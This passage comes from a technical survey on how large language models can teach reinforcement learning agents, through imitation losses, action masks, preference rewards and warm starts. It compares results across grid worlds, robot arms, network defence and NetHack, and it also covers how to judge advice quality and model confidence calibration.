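Suppose the door is blue and needs the blue key. The red key is straight ahead of the student and the blue key is to its left, so the correct move is to turn left. The untrained student chooses among three moves with equal probability. The language model tends to choose the red key, a mistake that Zhou and colleagues describe. If it recommends a single action, its advice is "forward" with probability 1. If its advice is instead a distribution based on ten replies, the probabilities might be 0.6 for forward (the red key), 0.3 for left (the blue key) and 0.1 for right (explore).

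The student's network gives each move a score z and makes the probabilities proportional to e^z. With a step size of 1, which keeps the numbers simple, one gradient step on the KL term changes each move's score by

λ · (π_T(a | s) − π(a | s)).

With λ = 1, the one-action recommendation raises forward's score by 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and lowers the scores of left and right by 0.33 each. The spread-out distribution raises forward's score by only 0.27 and lowers left's by 0.03 and right's by 0.23.

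Now suppose the student turned left and this move had an advantage of 0.6. The PPO term adds 0.6 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.4 to the score for turning left and subtracts 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 from the score for each of the other moves. The new probabilities are as follows.

| Update | Forward (wrong key) | Left (right key) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One-action advice, no reward signal | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
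| Spread-out advice, no reward signal | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| One-action advice with reward signal | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Spread-out advice with reward signal | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

After a good experience with the right key, the student still prefers the wrong key under the one-action advice but already prefers the right one under the spread-out advice. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, the reward outweighs both kinds of advice, and turning left reaches 0.46 even under the one-action advice.

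Repeated steps without a reward signal move the student's policy towards the teacher's. One-action advice then drives the probability of turning left towards zero, so the student stops trying the move that could correct its policy. The spread-out advice keeps that probability near 0.3, but the student learns more slowly when the teacher is right, since a single step raises the probability of the recommended move to 0.43, compared with 0.58 under one-action advice.

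Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on a task with two exit doors. Students learned faster when the advice spread probability across actions. They did about equally well whether those probabilities came from repeated queries or from the model's word probabilities. Because either exit works, the task favours advice that can recommend two actions at once. The benefit could be smaller where only one choice is right.

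### What the students of LLM4Teach achieved

In all four grid-world tasks, the student must unlock an exit door, and the teacher was ChatGLM-turbo. SimpleDoorKey has one key and one door, LavaDoorKey adds deadly squares, ColoredDoorKey requires a key that matches the door's colour, and DivergedDoorKey has two exits. In a fifth task, Nav & Pick, a simulated household robot drives to a table and picks up an object. Its teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

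Zhou and colleagues compared their student with the teacher acting alone, plain PPO and a hierarchical learner. The hierarchical learner has the same ready-made skills but must learn from reward which one to follow, so comparing the student with it is the fairest test of what the language model adds. The success rates come from 1,000 test runs per grid-world task and 100 runs of Nav & Pick.

| Task | Teacher alone | LLM4Teach student | Hierarchical learner | Plain PPO |
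|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 100% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 10.1% |
| LavaDoorKey | 54.6% | 90.9% | 85.1% | 5.0% |
| ColoredDoorKey | 46.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 6.6% |
| DivergedDoorKey | 37.2% | 93.1% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Nav & Pick | 62% | 69% | 12% | 0% |

By the end of training, the student performed much better than its teacher on the three harder grid-world tasks. In ColoredDoorKey, the teacher averaged 91 steps per episode and the student averaged 36. Training on these tasks ran for 20,000 iterations, and the teacher influenced only the first tenth of them. On SimpleDoorKey, for which Zhou and colleagues had designed the skills, the teacher was already almost perfect, and the student remained slightly worse.

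The language model mainly saved training time. The hierarchical learner needed more than 10,000 iterations, but it eventually matched the LLM4Teach student on SimpleDoorKey and beat it on ColoredDoorKey and DivergedDoorKey. The exception was Nav & Pick, where the hierarchical learner mostly failed. The student outscored its teacher on that task, 69% to 62%, but with 100 test runs the difference could easily be chance. The teacher's weight stayed above zero until iteration 10 million, where the learning curves end, so the Nav & Pick results don't show how the student would develop without guidance.

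Zhou and colleagues tried four schedules for λ on ColoredDoorKey, and only the one described above succeeded. A constant weight of 0.1 until iteration 2,000 failed, perhaps because it was too weak at the start. Linear decay from 10 to zero also failed, whether it took 1,000 or 2,000 iterations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the student's policy becomes unstable for a while when the teacher's guidance ends, and that a period of weak guidance prepares it for this. Their explanation is consistent with the slower linear decay, in which λ falls by 0.005 per iteration and so is below 0.1 for only the last 20 iterations, while the successful schedule holds it at 0.1 for 1,000. During those 1,000 iterations, the reward can correct the teacher's errors while the teacher still keeps the student roughly on course.

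A designer therefore has to tune the schedule. Zhou and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb, which is to end the first phase when the divergence between student and teacher stops falling and remove the teacher after twice as many iterations. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) adopts the same loss for agents that defend computer networks.

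### Learning the order of ready-made skills

*LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023) also gives the student a set of skills, but uses the language model to guide which skill the student tries next. The model's influence fades during training, and the finished policy runs without it. The experiments used MiniGrid, Crafter and SkillHack, which is a set of small tasks built from NetHack.

In one SkillHack task, the student has to pick up a sword, wield it and kill a monster. In another, it must find a wand of cold or a frost horn, freeze a path across lava and cross to a staircase. The guided student learned much faster than the comparison methods. It was given the skills, so it mostly had to learn what order to use them in, and most of that order follows from common sense about swords and lava. The comparisons were a hierarchical learner without a language model and a perfect high-level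 policy. The language model wasn't tested acting alone, so the results can't show whether the student surpassed its teacher.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan et al., 2025) uses a fixed language model as a prior, a starting belief about which actions are likely to be good, and combines it with what the student learns. When students learned from recorded data alone, the prior cut the number of samples they needed by more than 90%.

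### Imitating a program that GPT-4 wrote

Robot arms need continuous movement commands many times per second, so querying a language model for each one is impractical. *RLingua* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) therefore had GPT-4 write a control program once and trained the student to imitate it. GPT-4 first divides the task into phases, such as moving above the cube and closing the gripper, and then writes rules for each phase in Python. A person watches the result and describes what went wrong.

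That feedback could be essential. GPT-4's first program for picking up a cube opened the gripper whenever its fingers were less than 6 cm apart. The gripper would close on the 4 cm cube and immediately let go, so the code for moving the cube to its target could never run. The user replied that the robot should hold the object firmly after grasping it, and GPT-4 added a check for whether the gripper already held the cube.

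In RLingua, the program chooses the action during training with a probability that starts at 25% and decays exponentially. RLingua stores the program's steps and the student's steps in separate memories. The student, a TD3 learner, maximises its estimated action value on its own steps. On the program's steps, it minimises the squared difference between its action and the program's.

RLingua differs from LLM4Teach in two ways. Its imitation term keeps its full weight of 1 throughout training, although the program soon takes few of the steps. In the simpler set of tasks, the program's share falls to about 2% after 50,000 steps. The student also bases its value estimates only on its own steps, so the program's successes help only by leading the student to behave in ways that earn it rewards.

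Chen and colleagues tested RLingua on five simple robot-arm tasks with four seeds each. The student ended level with or above GPT-4's program on four of them:

- Reaching a point was easy for the program, which always succeeded. The student matched it and reached 80% success in less than a quarter of the steps that plain TD3 needed.
- In pushing a cube, the student reached 80% success in less than half the steps.
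- Sliding a cube and picking one up gave the program trouble, because friction with the table was low and a cube that slipped could slide out of reach. After the same number of steps, the student's success rate was far higher than plain TD3's.
- On stacking two cubes, the program succeeded 44% of the time, while the student and plain TD3 almost always failed.

Chen and colleagues attribute the stacking failure to the length of the task, which makes rewards rarer and imitation harder. When they split stacking into two pick-and-place tasks, the student could solve each one. RLingua's separation of the two memories may also have contributed to the failure, because the program's successful stacks could not raise the student's value estimates.

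In a second set of 12 tasks, such as closing a jar and unplugging a charger, the student succeeded more than 80% of the time on each, while plain TD3 failed completely on ten. Some of GPT-4's programs planned paths that the arm couldn't follow, but the student learned to avoid the problem and did better than the program. However, Chen and colleagues drew the 12 tasks from 34 that they considered suitable, out of 108 in the collection. They excluded tasks that need a curved path, such as opening a door, tasks with too many stages for GPT-4, and tasks where one exploratory mistake, such as tipping over a cup, is hard to undo.

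The imitation term has a constant weight, so in theory it should keep pulling the students towards the program's errors. The students still surpassed the program, perhaps because the term applies only to states in the program's memory.

### A warm start from ten episodes

In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (Duong, Yang and Zhang, 2025), the teacher finishes its work before the student starts to act. In their method, LORO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 plays ten episodes, reasoning step by step before each move. The student's network trains on these episodes for 1,000 steps with an off-policy learning algorithm, then continues training on its own experience. Because the student learns from the recorded rewards, the language model can play badly overall as long as its episodes include the states a good policy would reach and the actions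 it would take.

The experiments with LORO covered six small standard tasks, including balancing a pole, CliffWalking and MountainCar, with five seeds each. The students surpassed both their teacher and a 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. They learned the optimal policy with between a tenth and a half of the data that unaided students needed. In four of the tasks, the unaided students also learned that policy, so the warm start saved time but didn't improve the final result.

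Duong and colleagues then found that students that pretrained on the model's episodes and then discarded them did better than students that skipped pretraining and mixed the episodes into their memory. This is a little surprising, because earlier work on combining recorded and new data had found that pretraining could make a student too cautious. Duong and colleagues suspect that fitting the network closely to a few good episodes helps here. Pretraining on random play, or on the early attempts of an unaided student, did not help, so the benefit came from the quality of the model's play.

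LORO is meant for tasks with frequent rewards. On the key-and-door task, its student would have nothing to learn from after ten failed episodes. Kadkol tried a value warm start, including with deliberately damaged advice. The warm start addresses sparse rewards by teaching the network which states look promising.

### Imitating only when the student is unsure

A fixed schedule reduces the teacher's influence equally in every state, even though the student may have mastered some states and never seen others. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a system that consults the teacher only when the student is uncertain. SAGE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the student's policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three actions, equal probabilities score 1, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 score about 0.36. When the entropy exceeds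 a fixed threshold, SAGE shows the current image to a vision-language model, which answers in words, and the student carries out the suggested action.

PPO can't treat the teacher's actions as the student's own, so SAGE divides the data. It applies the PPO loss only to steps the student chose and an imitation loss to steps the teacher chose. It estimates values from all the steps, because early in training the teacher's may be the only ones that lead to a reward. This division removes the error in the action probabilities, but a poor action by the student can still get a high value estimate if the teacher's later actions make up for it.

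In SAGE, copying a wrong suggestion would make the student both worse and more confident, so it would stop asking for help in similar states. To limit this, SAGE multiplies the imitation loss on each step by exp(A/τ), where A is the estimated advantage of the teacher's action and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.37. The weights can't separate good advice from bad until the student has seen some rewards, so Bonetta and colleagues present them as an optional refinement.

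Students trained for 100,000 steps in most environments and were then tested without the teacher, in layouts they had not seen. SAGE improved on plain PPO most clearly in CardMaze, two grid-world tasks and an exploratory test with household tasks. In CardMaze, the student gets a reward only after five correct choices in a row, each time picking the one card out of four that matches the suit of a given card. Random guessing succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so even an unreliable teacher can make the first success far more likely.

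In some environments, the trained students outperformed the vision-language model that had taught them. SAGE helped little where PPO could already find the reward or where the teacher's actions didn't lead to useful experience. When Bonetta and colleagues replaced the model with a rule-based teacher that knew the solution, SAGE solved tasks that PPO couldn't solve even with much longer training.

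## Ways of teaching compared side by side

The experiments described so far mostly compare one way of teaching with no teaching. Comparing gains across them would not show which design is best, because the tasks, teachers and students also differ. LLM4Teach's students started with ready-made skills and imitated ChatGLM-turbo in small grid worlds, while Motif's students learned NetHack from rewards based on Llama 2's preferences. A larger gain in one could come from the design, the skills or an easier game. A student that almost never succeeds without a teacher also has much more room to improve. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

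A fair comparison keeps the teacher, the task and the learning algorithm the same and varies only the point at which the advice enters. Few studies come close, and the best-controlled one did not use a language model.

### One trained teacher, four entry points

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) taught student agents to defend a simulated computer network in the CybORG environment. An attacker tries to spread through the network's 13 computers, or hosts, towards the operational server. At each step, the student chooses an action, such as restoring a compromised machine, and a host to perform it on.

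The teacher was another reinforcement learning agent, which Tholl and colleagues had trained for only 100 episodes so that the students could overtake it in a reasonable time. It recommended one action in each state, and the students received this advice in four different ways. All students used PPO with the same settings, and each result is an average over 10 runs of 500 episodes.

| Entry point | How the advice entered | Result |
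|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss | The teacher's choice alone determined the policy loss at first; its share then fell by 25 percentage points every eight episodes | Reached the teacher's level by about episode 20 |
| Action mask | Only the recommended action was possible for eight episodes; the others then gradually became available | Reward of about 50 at the start, with a dip to about 40 as the mask faded |
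| Reward | A fading bonus of 2.5 for the recommended action, or 1 for another action on the recommended host | No noticeable gain |
| Input | The recommended action became part of the student's observation | No noticeable gain |

The unaided student reached the teacher's level at about episode 110, about 90 episodes later than the imitating students, and caught up with them at about episode 180. Training the teacher had taken 100 episodes, so the imitation loss saves episodes overall only if several students share the teacher.

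Masking gave the best early performance, but much of that was the teacher's own, because the mask at first allowed only the action the teacher recommended. Performance dipped when the student had to choose for itself. The mask also weakens faster than its schedule suggests. In its second stage, it multiplies the probability of every action except the recommended one by 0.25, so a student that still chose evenly among 100 actions would pick the recommended one only about 4% of the time. A looser mask, which allowed any action on the recommended host, gave a lower start and a smaller dip.

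The bonus may have failed because an untrained student rarely earns it. The student must first choose the recommended action, which happens about once in 100 steps when it is choosing among 100 actions. An imitation loss trains the student toward the recommended action in every state, whatever the student does. The experiment also tested only a plain bonus of one size for agreeing with the teacher, not potential-based shaping or rewards for progress like those that language models wrote in Motif and Eureka.

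Putting advice in the input gave the student the most freedom, but the student seems never to have learned to use the advice. Tholl and colleagues tried three numerical codes for the recommended action. They then used LIME, which changes the inputs slightly to estimate how much each one affects the chosen action. With one code, the input for the recommended action ranked second in influence by episode 500, yet that action was not among the student's four most likely choices. With another, the student favoured the recommended action, but the input counted slightly against it. The test used variations of a single state, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the flat learning curves. The student had to learn what the code meant from reward alone, and by the time it could have done so, it may no longer have needed the advice.

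A teacher is most valuable when rewards are sparse, but CybORG gives frequent feedback. With sparse rewards, the student without a teacher might never have caught up.

### The best combination with a language model as teacher

Using a language model removes the work of preparing the teacher. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl and four co-authors used one as the teacher in the same environment. They first tested three pairs of methods, again with a trained agent as the teacher: input with bonus, mask with input, and mask with imitation loss. Only the last pair gave both a good start and a smooth handover. The mask leads the student to good moves from the first episode, and the imitation loss trains the student's network to make the same moves, so performance drops less when the mask fades. Students given a mask and advice in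 the input started equally well but did worse than the unaided student once the guidance ended.

To choose a language model, they wrote 100 questions about networks under attack and gave them to four small open models trained on security text. They marked the answers by hand, with half a mark for a partly correct one, because an automatic similarity score had proved unreliable. It gave 0.87 to an answer that ignored a compromised operational server but only 0.76 to a sensible alternative to the expected answer.

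The winner, Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, scored 45.5 out of 100 when the questions used a structured data format, but 18 when they used sentences. Another model, Z7sec, did better with sentences, scoring 35 compared with 22 for structured data. On the 40 hard questions, which involved 8 to 13 hosts and so were closest to the real task, the winner scored 14.

The host names in the prompt also biased the model, which often gave priority to hosts labelled "enterprise" over the operational server, despite explicit instructions. Replacing the names with labels such as "host1" reduced this bias, but the model then favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt. The researchers then listed the hosts in order of importance and added the distance from each key host to the operational server. This made the bias towards earlier hosts useful, but it also meant that the designers supplied part of the answer.

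The mask and the imitation loss stayed at full strength for 32 episodes, then faded out by episode 64. In the first version, the language model recommended a single action. Students learned faster than the unaided baseline, but their results varied much more across runs, especially from episode 5,200 to 6,600.

The researchers traced the instability to the student's overconfidence. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, a student gave 99.96% of its probability to one action and 0.03% to the next. An agent that had trained alone for 10,000 episodes gave its top two actions 55% and 22%. The student would try something other than its top action only about four times in 10,000 steps, too rarely to correct a wrong choice. The researchers add that when one action has nearly all the probability, small changes in the network's scores can cause sudden, large changes in the other probabilities.

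In the second version, the advice was a probability distribution, as in LLM4Teach. A program read the model's probabilities for the word naming the action and the word naming the host, discarded invalid words and multiplied the two probabilities, because querying the model once for each possible action would have taken too long. If "restore" had a probability of 0.7 and "host8" 0.6, restoring host8 got 0.42 before rescaling. This shortcut assumes that the choice of host doesn't depend on the action. If the model would restore one machine but only analyse another, the product also gives some probability to analysing the first and restoring the second.

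Even so, the distribution worked better. After the guidance ended, students taught with it averaged a reward of about 68, compared with about 59 for those taught with single recommendations. They started at about 55, compared with 25 for the unaided baseline, though the model was helping to choose their moves at that stage. The baseline didn't catch up until about episode 4,800, which is the basis for the claim that guided students converged about 4,500 episodes sooner. Final performance was about the same.

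This lead lasted far longer than the 180 episodes in the first study. The language model may have been a better teacher than an agent that stopped training after 100 episodes, and the period of guidance was also longer. The study doesn't show how the entry points rank for language models, because the researchers tested their language model only with the combination that had worked best for a trained agent.

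### Acting compared with supplying rewards

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, asked whether a language model is more useful as the player or as the source of a reward. They tested both uses on five difficult web-page tasks (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, NetHack, and three Meta-World robot-arm tasks, and averaged the results over 10 seeds.

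They first compared four kinds of reward, in each case training a student without any reward from the task itself:

- The model scored each observation directly, from 0 to 5.
- The model compared pairs of observations, and a small network learned a reward from its preferences, as in Motif.
- The model wrote the reward as code.
- A program measured the similarity between the observation and a description of the goal.

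Only the preference-based reward worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks but fell well behind in NetHack, and similarity-based rewards did worst overall. Coded rewards could match preference-based ones, but only with a top commercial model and with expert demonstrations or specialised knowledge of the task. The lead author had also led the work on Motif, so the preference method probably benefited from more experience than the others did.

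Klissarov and colleagues then compared the preference students with GPT-4o choosing every action itself, using worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism. The preference students' rewards came from smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. GPT-4o matched the preference students on the web tasks and did much worse on all the others. Since GPT-4o was the stronger model, model strength cannot explain why the preference students did better.

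Practice can explain part of the difference in results, because the students trained extensively in each environment while GPT-4o had only its prompt. The comparison therefore supports using a language model to train an agent rather than using it as the agent. It doesn't show that rewards teach better than suggested actions, because no student learned from GPT-4o's suggestions. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so its results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would play.

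Poor knowledge of how the environments work may have held GPT-4o back. In a separate test, a language model did little better than guessing when it had to pick the true next observation from a pair, or the action that had led from one observation to the next. When asked to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A judge can avoid this problem because it only has to recognise progress.

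In the key-and-door task, the preference-based reward rose when the student picked up the key and again when it opened the door, and the student learned the task in a fraction of the steps it needed with the sparse reward alone. In Wordle, the preference-based reward correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal policy. Across the four domains, students averaged 89.9 when trained on preferences and 86.3 when trained on rewards designed by people.

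That average includes a task for which PaliGemma needed extra training. In this task, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and PaliGemma interpreted the images so poorly that its rewards led to only 15% success. Training it on about 100 captioned images improved the student's results considerably and barely affected PaliGemma's general abilities. Klissarov and colleagues also used expert demonstrations to train PaliGemma to choose the arm's actions itself. They concluded that this can give better results on the task, but that the model then loses most of its previous knowledge. Training the model to act may therefore be the better choice when expert data is available and there is only one task to solve.

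### Suggested actions against preference rewards

Later studies tested a design that Klissarov and colleagues had left out, in which the student learns from actions the model suggests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, used the same three robot-arm tasks. In VARL, their system, GPT-5 receives batches of the student's recent steps and suggests a better action for each. An imitation loss trains the student towards these suggestions, except where it would already do something similar. In most tasks, this loss applies only for the first 30,000 of 500,000 steps. VARL did about as well as two preference-based methods, RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM, at opening a drawer and kicking a ball, and better at sweeping. It made three batch queries, compared with 5,000 for each of the other methods.

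VARL's students started from the default position, while the other students started closer to the target, which made their task easier. But VARL's students learned from the task's own reward as well as from the advice, whereas the preference methods guide the student with a learned reward. The first difference favors the preference methods and the second favors VARL, so either could be better even though their students did about equally well.

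Bonetta and colleagues made a closer comparison when they tested SAGE, their system that asks for advice only when the student is uncertain. They used one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, in five ways on the same six tasks. Besides SAGE and letting the model play, they tested three other kinds of student:

- RL-VLM-F students learned from a reward based on the model's preferences.
- LVLM2P students imitated probabilities that the model wrote out as numbers at every step.
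- DAgger students imitated the action that the model named in every state they visited, without using the task's reward.

All students were tested without the teacher. The scores are average returns over three seeds, using the best result from each run. Higher is better, and a perfect score in EZPoints, an arithmetic card game, is 10.

| Method | FrozenLake | EZPoints | CardMaze | Fetch | GoToDoor | LavaGap |
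|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.945 |
| Model plays | 0.117 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.310 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| RL-VLM-F | 0.007 | −0.450 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.190 |
| LVLM2P | 0.000 | −2.868 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| DAgger | 0.007 | −3.970 | 0.993 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| SAGE | 0.103 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.688 |

Preferences, the best source of reward in 2024, brought no clear gain on any of these tasks and made results much worse in LavaGap, which plain PPO solves. Bonetta and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble judging progress between nearly identical images. Klissarov and colleagues' model mostly judged text, which can include a short, explicit message that a door has opened.

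SAGE was the best or joint best trained student on every task except LavaGap, but its gain was large and consistent only in CardMaze. DAgger did equally well there, although it trained for 25,000 steps instead of 100,000. In GoToDoor, SAGE's lead over PPO was about as large as the variation between seeds. Reporting the best result from each run also overstates the performance of methods whose results fluctuate.

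Using a different teacher could change how the methods compare. When Gemma 3 replaced Qwen as the teacher in SAGE, the students' score rose from 0 to a perfect 10 in EZPoints but fell from 0.688 to 0 in LavaGap.

The study also tested SAGE's students without the imitation loss. They still followed the model's advice when they were uncertain, but their scores collapsed on all the tasks they had been able to learn. Even a rule-based teacher that knew the solution did not help them. In LavaGap, they scored 0 with this teacher, while unaided students scored 0.945. This is the masking problem Ma and colleagues described, in which the student learns nothing directly from the steps the teacher controls. Weighting the imitation loss by advantage made no consistent difference.

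### How errors change the order

Researchers compared ways to use a human teacher's feedback long before language models became teachers. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone tested eight ways to combine a person's feedback with the task's reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they found that feedback worked best when it influenced which action the student chose, and less well when it changed the learning update.

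Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this order depends on how often the teacher is right. Their simulated teacher, whose accuracy they could set, marked one action in each state as right and the others as wrong. They compared two methods that affect the student's choice with two that affect what it learns. Action biasing adds the teacher's mark to an action's Q estimate only when the student chooses, and control sharing sometimes lets the teacher choose. Reward shaping adds the mark to the reward, and Q augmentation adds it to the Q estimate that the student learns. They averaged each result over 20 runs.

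Action biasing and control sharing beat the other two methods in a small Pac-Man game where the teacher always gave advice and was right 55% of the time. The other two did no better than plain Q-learning. In Cart-Pole, where the student balances a pole by moving a cart left or right, a teacher that was right 50% of the time hurt learning with every method, and students using control sharing never learned the task. When the teacher was right 51% of the time, reward shaping did slightly better than plain Q-learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that action biasing and control sharing do far worse than the other two methods when the teacher makes many errors.

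These percentages understate the difference between the two games. Pac-Man has four moves, so a teacher that is right 55% of the time is more than twice as accurate as random guessing. Cart-Pole has two, so a teacher that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Direct control thus did well in Pac-Man, where the teacher was imperfect but informative, and badly in Cart-Pole, where its advice was useless.

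The size of the marks also mattered. When Yu and colleagues raised them from 10 to 100 in Cart-Pole, only a few errors badly hurt reward shaping and Q augmentation. The game's own reward is 1 per step, so even a mark of 10 was large by comparison. Tholl and colleagues' null result for reward shaping rests on one pair of bonuses, so it might change with bonuses of a different size.

No method was best at every setting. Yu and colleagues got the best results by choosing among the four methods before each episode, based on the rewards each method had produced so far.

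They also tested ten volunteers as teachers. In Pac-Man, the students learned better from people than from the simulated teacher, even though it followed an optimal policy. That policy covered only one way to win, so the simulated teacher marked every other move as wrong, while people approved of several good strategies. Tholl and his co-authors found much the same with their language model, whose advice worked better as a distribution over actions than as a single action.

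A comparison can also fail to show a difference between methods because the task is too easy or too hard. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared expert advice, reward shaping and no help in the Atari game *Kangaroo*. All the students learned all three rules of good play that the researchers checked for when the game had no enemies, but only one of four when it included a monkey.

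### What ranking survives

The most consistent result is that students that learn with PPO do better when they both follow the teacher's actions and learn to imitate them than when they only follow them. Tholl and colleagues found this in network defence and Bonetta and colleagues in visual puzzles, with different teachers and different rules for when to follow the advice. The result probably doesn't carry over to off-policy students such as DQN, which can learn directly from the teacher's steps. For PPO students, an imitation loss alone is the next best option, since Tholl and colleagues found that it led to faster learning than a mask alone.

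It is not settled whether suggested actions or rewards work better. Rewards based on preferences did well where the model could read about events in words. Suggested actions did at least as well in the two later studies, though both tested their own authors' systems. The choice probably depends on whether the model is better at judging progress or at choosing moves in the task. A limit on queries could also change the ranking. *MIRA* (2026), which treats the language model's guidance as a scarce resource, may help show this with its comparison at small query budgets. Advice in the student's input ranks last for now, but the only evidence comes from numerical codes in a single environment.

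## How good the advice is, and what bad advice does

When a taught student does badly, the advice may have been wrong, or the student may have failed to learn from good advice. Final scores alone don't show which happened. Researchers have therefore tested teachers with no student in training, and have also damaged good advice by a known amount.

### Choosing what to tell a learner

A teacher that knows the best action must still choose what to tell the learner, because some correct advice is useless to a particular learner. Fachantidis and colleagues made this point about novices who follow one hint and then return to their own poor policy. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models take the learner into account, using a puzzle that an earlier study had given to people.

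The puzzle consists of circles worth different numbers of points, connected by lines. A simulated learner starts at the top and moves down from circle to circle, collecting the points. It knows only some of the lines and takes the best route it knows. The teacher, a language model, receives a list of all the lines, the points and the learner's route. It then reveals one line, and the learner plans again.

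In one example from the instructions, the learner moves through circles worth 2, 1 and 1 points, for a total of 4. Another line leads from the second circle to one worth 3 points. A learner that knew this line would have used it, so the teacher can infer that the learner doesn't know it. Revealing it raises the total to 6.

Harootonian and colleagues compared each model's choices with several formulas for picking a line. The formula for a "Bayes-optimal" teacher covers every set K of lines that the learner might know, weighted by how likely that set is given the route. The score of a line x is

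U(x) = Σ P(K | route) · [V(K + x) − V(K)],

summed over the sets K, where V(K) is the number of points on the best route within K. The score is thus the expected gain for this learner. A much simpler rule, the reward heuristic, adds up the points at the two ends of a line and ignores the learner altogether. Both pick the same line in the example, but on some graphs the heuristic picks a poor one.

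The study covered a dozen language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each worked through 20 graphs and their mirror images without feedback, usually in 30 to 40 separate runs. The Bayes-optimal formula fit most models' choices best, and most models scored close to what the formula would achieve. People had split into a group that reasoned about the learner and a lower-scoring group that relied on simple rules. A few models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, showed a similar mixture across their runs.

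A second experiment tried to improve the teaching with prompts. Each run had 15 practice graphs, followed by five test graphs on which the reward heuristic fails. In some runs, before each practice choice, the model had to name three lines that the learner probably didn't know. In others, it had to name three lines attached to the largest rewards. The models did both as asked. On the test graphs, which didn't include the extra step, models that had practised naming unknown lines showed no consistent gain, although people who practised the same step became better teachers. Naming high-reward lines lowered several models' test scores.

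Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in effort. People find it tiring to work out what someone else knows, so they fall back on simple rules unless something prompts them to do it. A language model may not have this difficulty, and most of the models were already choosing well. The models' answers in the extra step may also have had little influence on the choices that followed. Some models taught worse even during practice, when their own list of unknown lines was directly above the question. So even if a language model describes a student's weaknesses correctly, a designer can't assume that its advice will use the description.

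The good fit doesn't prove that the models reason about what the learner knows, because a learned shortcut could lead to the same choices. The puzzle also leaves out the hardest part of advising a reinforcement learning student, because the teacher has a complete and correct map and the learner makes perfect use of a single fact. On the key-and-door task, the teacher would have to work out the right move from a description, and the student would need many examples to learn it.

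### Whether confidence reveals wrong advice

A student could discount bad advice if the teacher's confidence were lower when the advice was wrong. Designers can ask the model how confident it is or calculate its confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible words.

Models' stated confidence is usually too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers command-line tasks, the average prediction exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

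Overconfidence by a constant amount would be easy to correct, provided that confidence was still higher for good attempts than for bad ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats stated confidence as useful for ranking, but not as a probability until it has been recalibrated. For a small model, even the ranking can fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The score was the probability that a step from a successful attempt had higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.52 on household tasks, 0.58 in text adventures and 0.46 in online shopping. The entropy of its word probabilities predicted the outcome better in all three.

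Training the model to match its stated confidence to the outcome raised these scores to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Part of the gain may come from the model tracking how far the episode has gone. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the reply scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on two of the three. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and reply length, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence stayed near chance.

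These scores measure the outcome of a whole task, but a student needs to know whether a single suggested move is right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of options and gives each a probability. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on ordinary classification and multiple-choice questions. It chose the optimal action in 90% of Blackjack decisions but completed only 21% of the missions in a text version of BabyAI, where it often repeated actions that had had no effect. The open model Qwen3.8-27B had the same failures in BabyAI. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may therefore still suggest bad moves, and its probabilities may not reveal which ones are bad.

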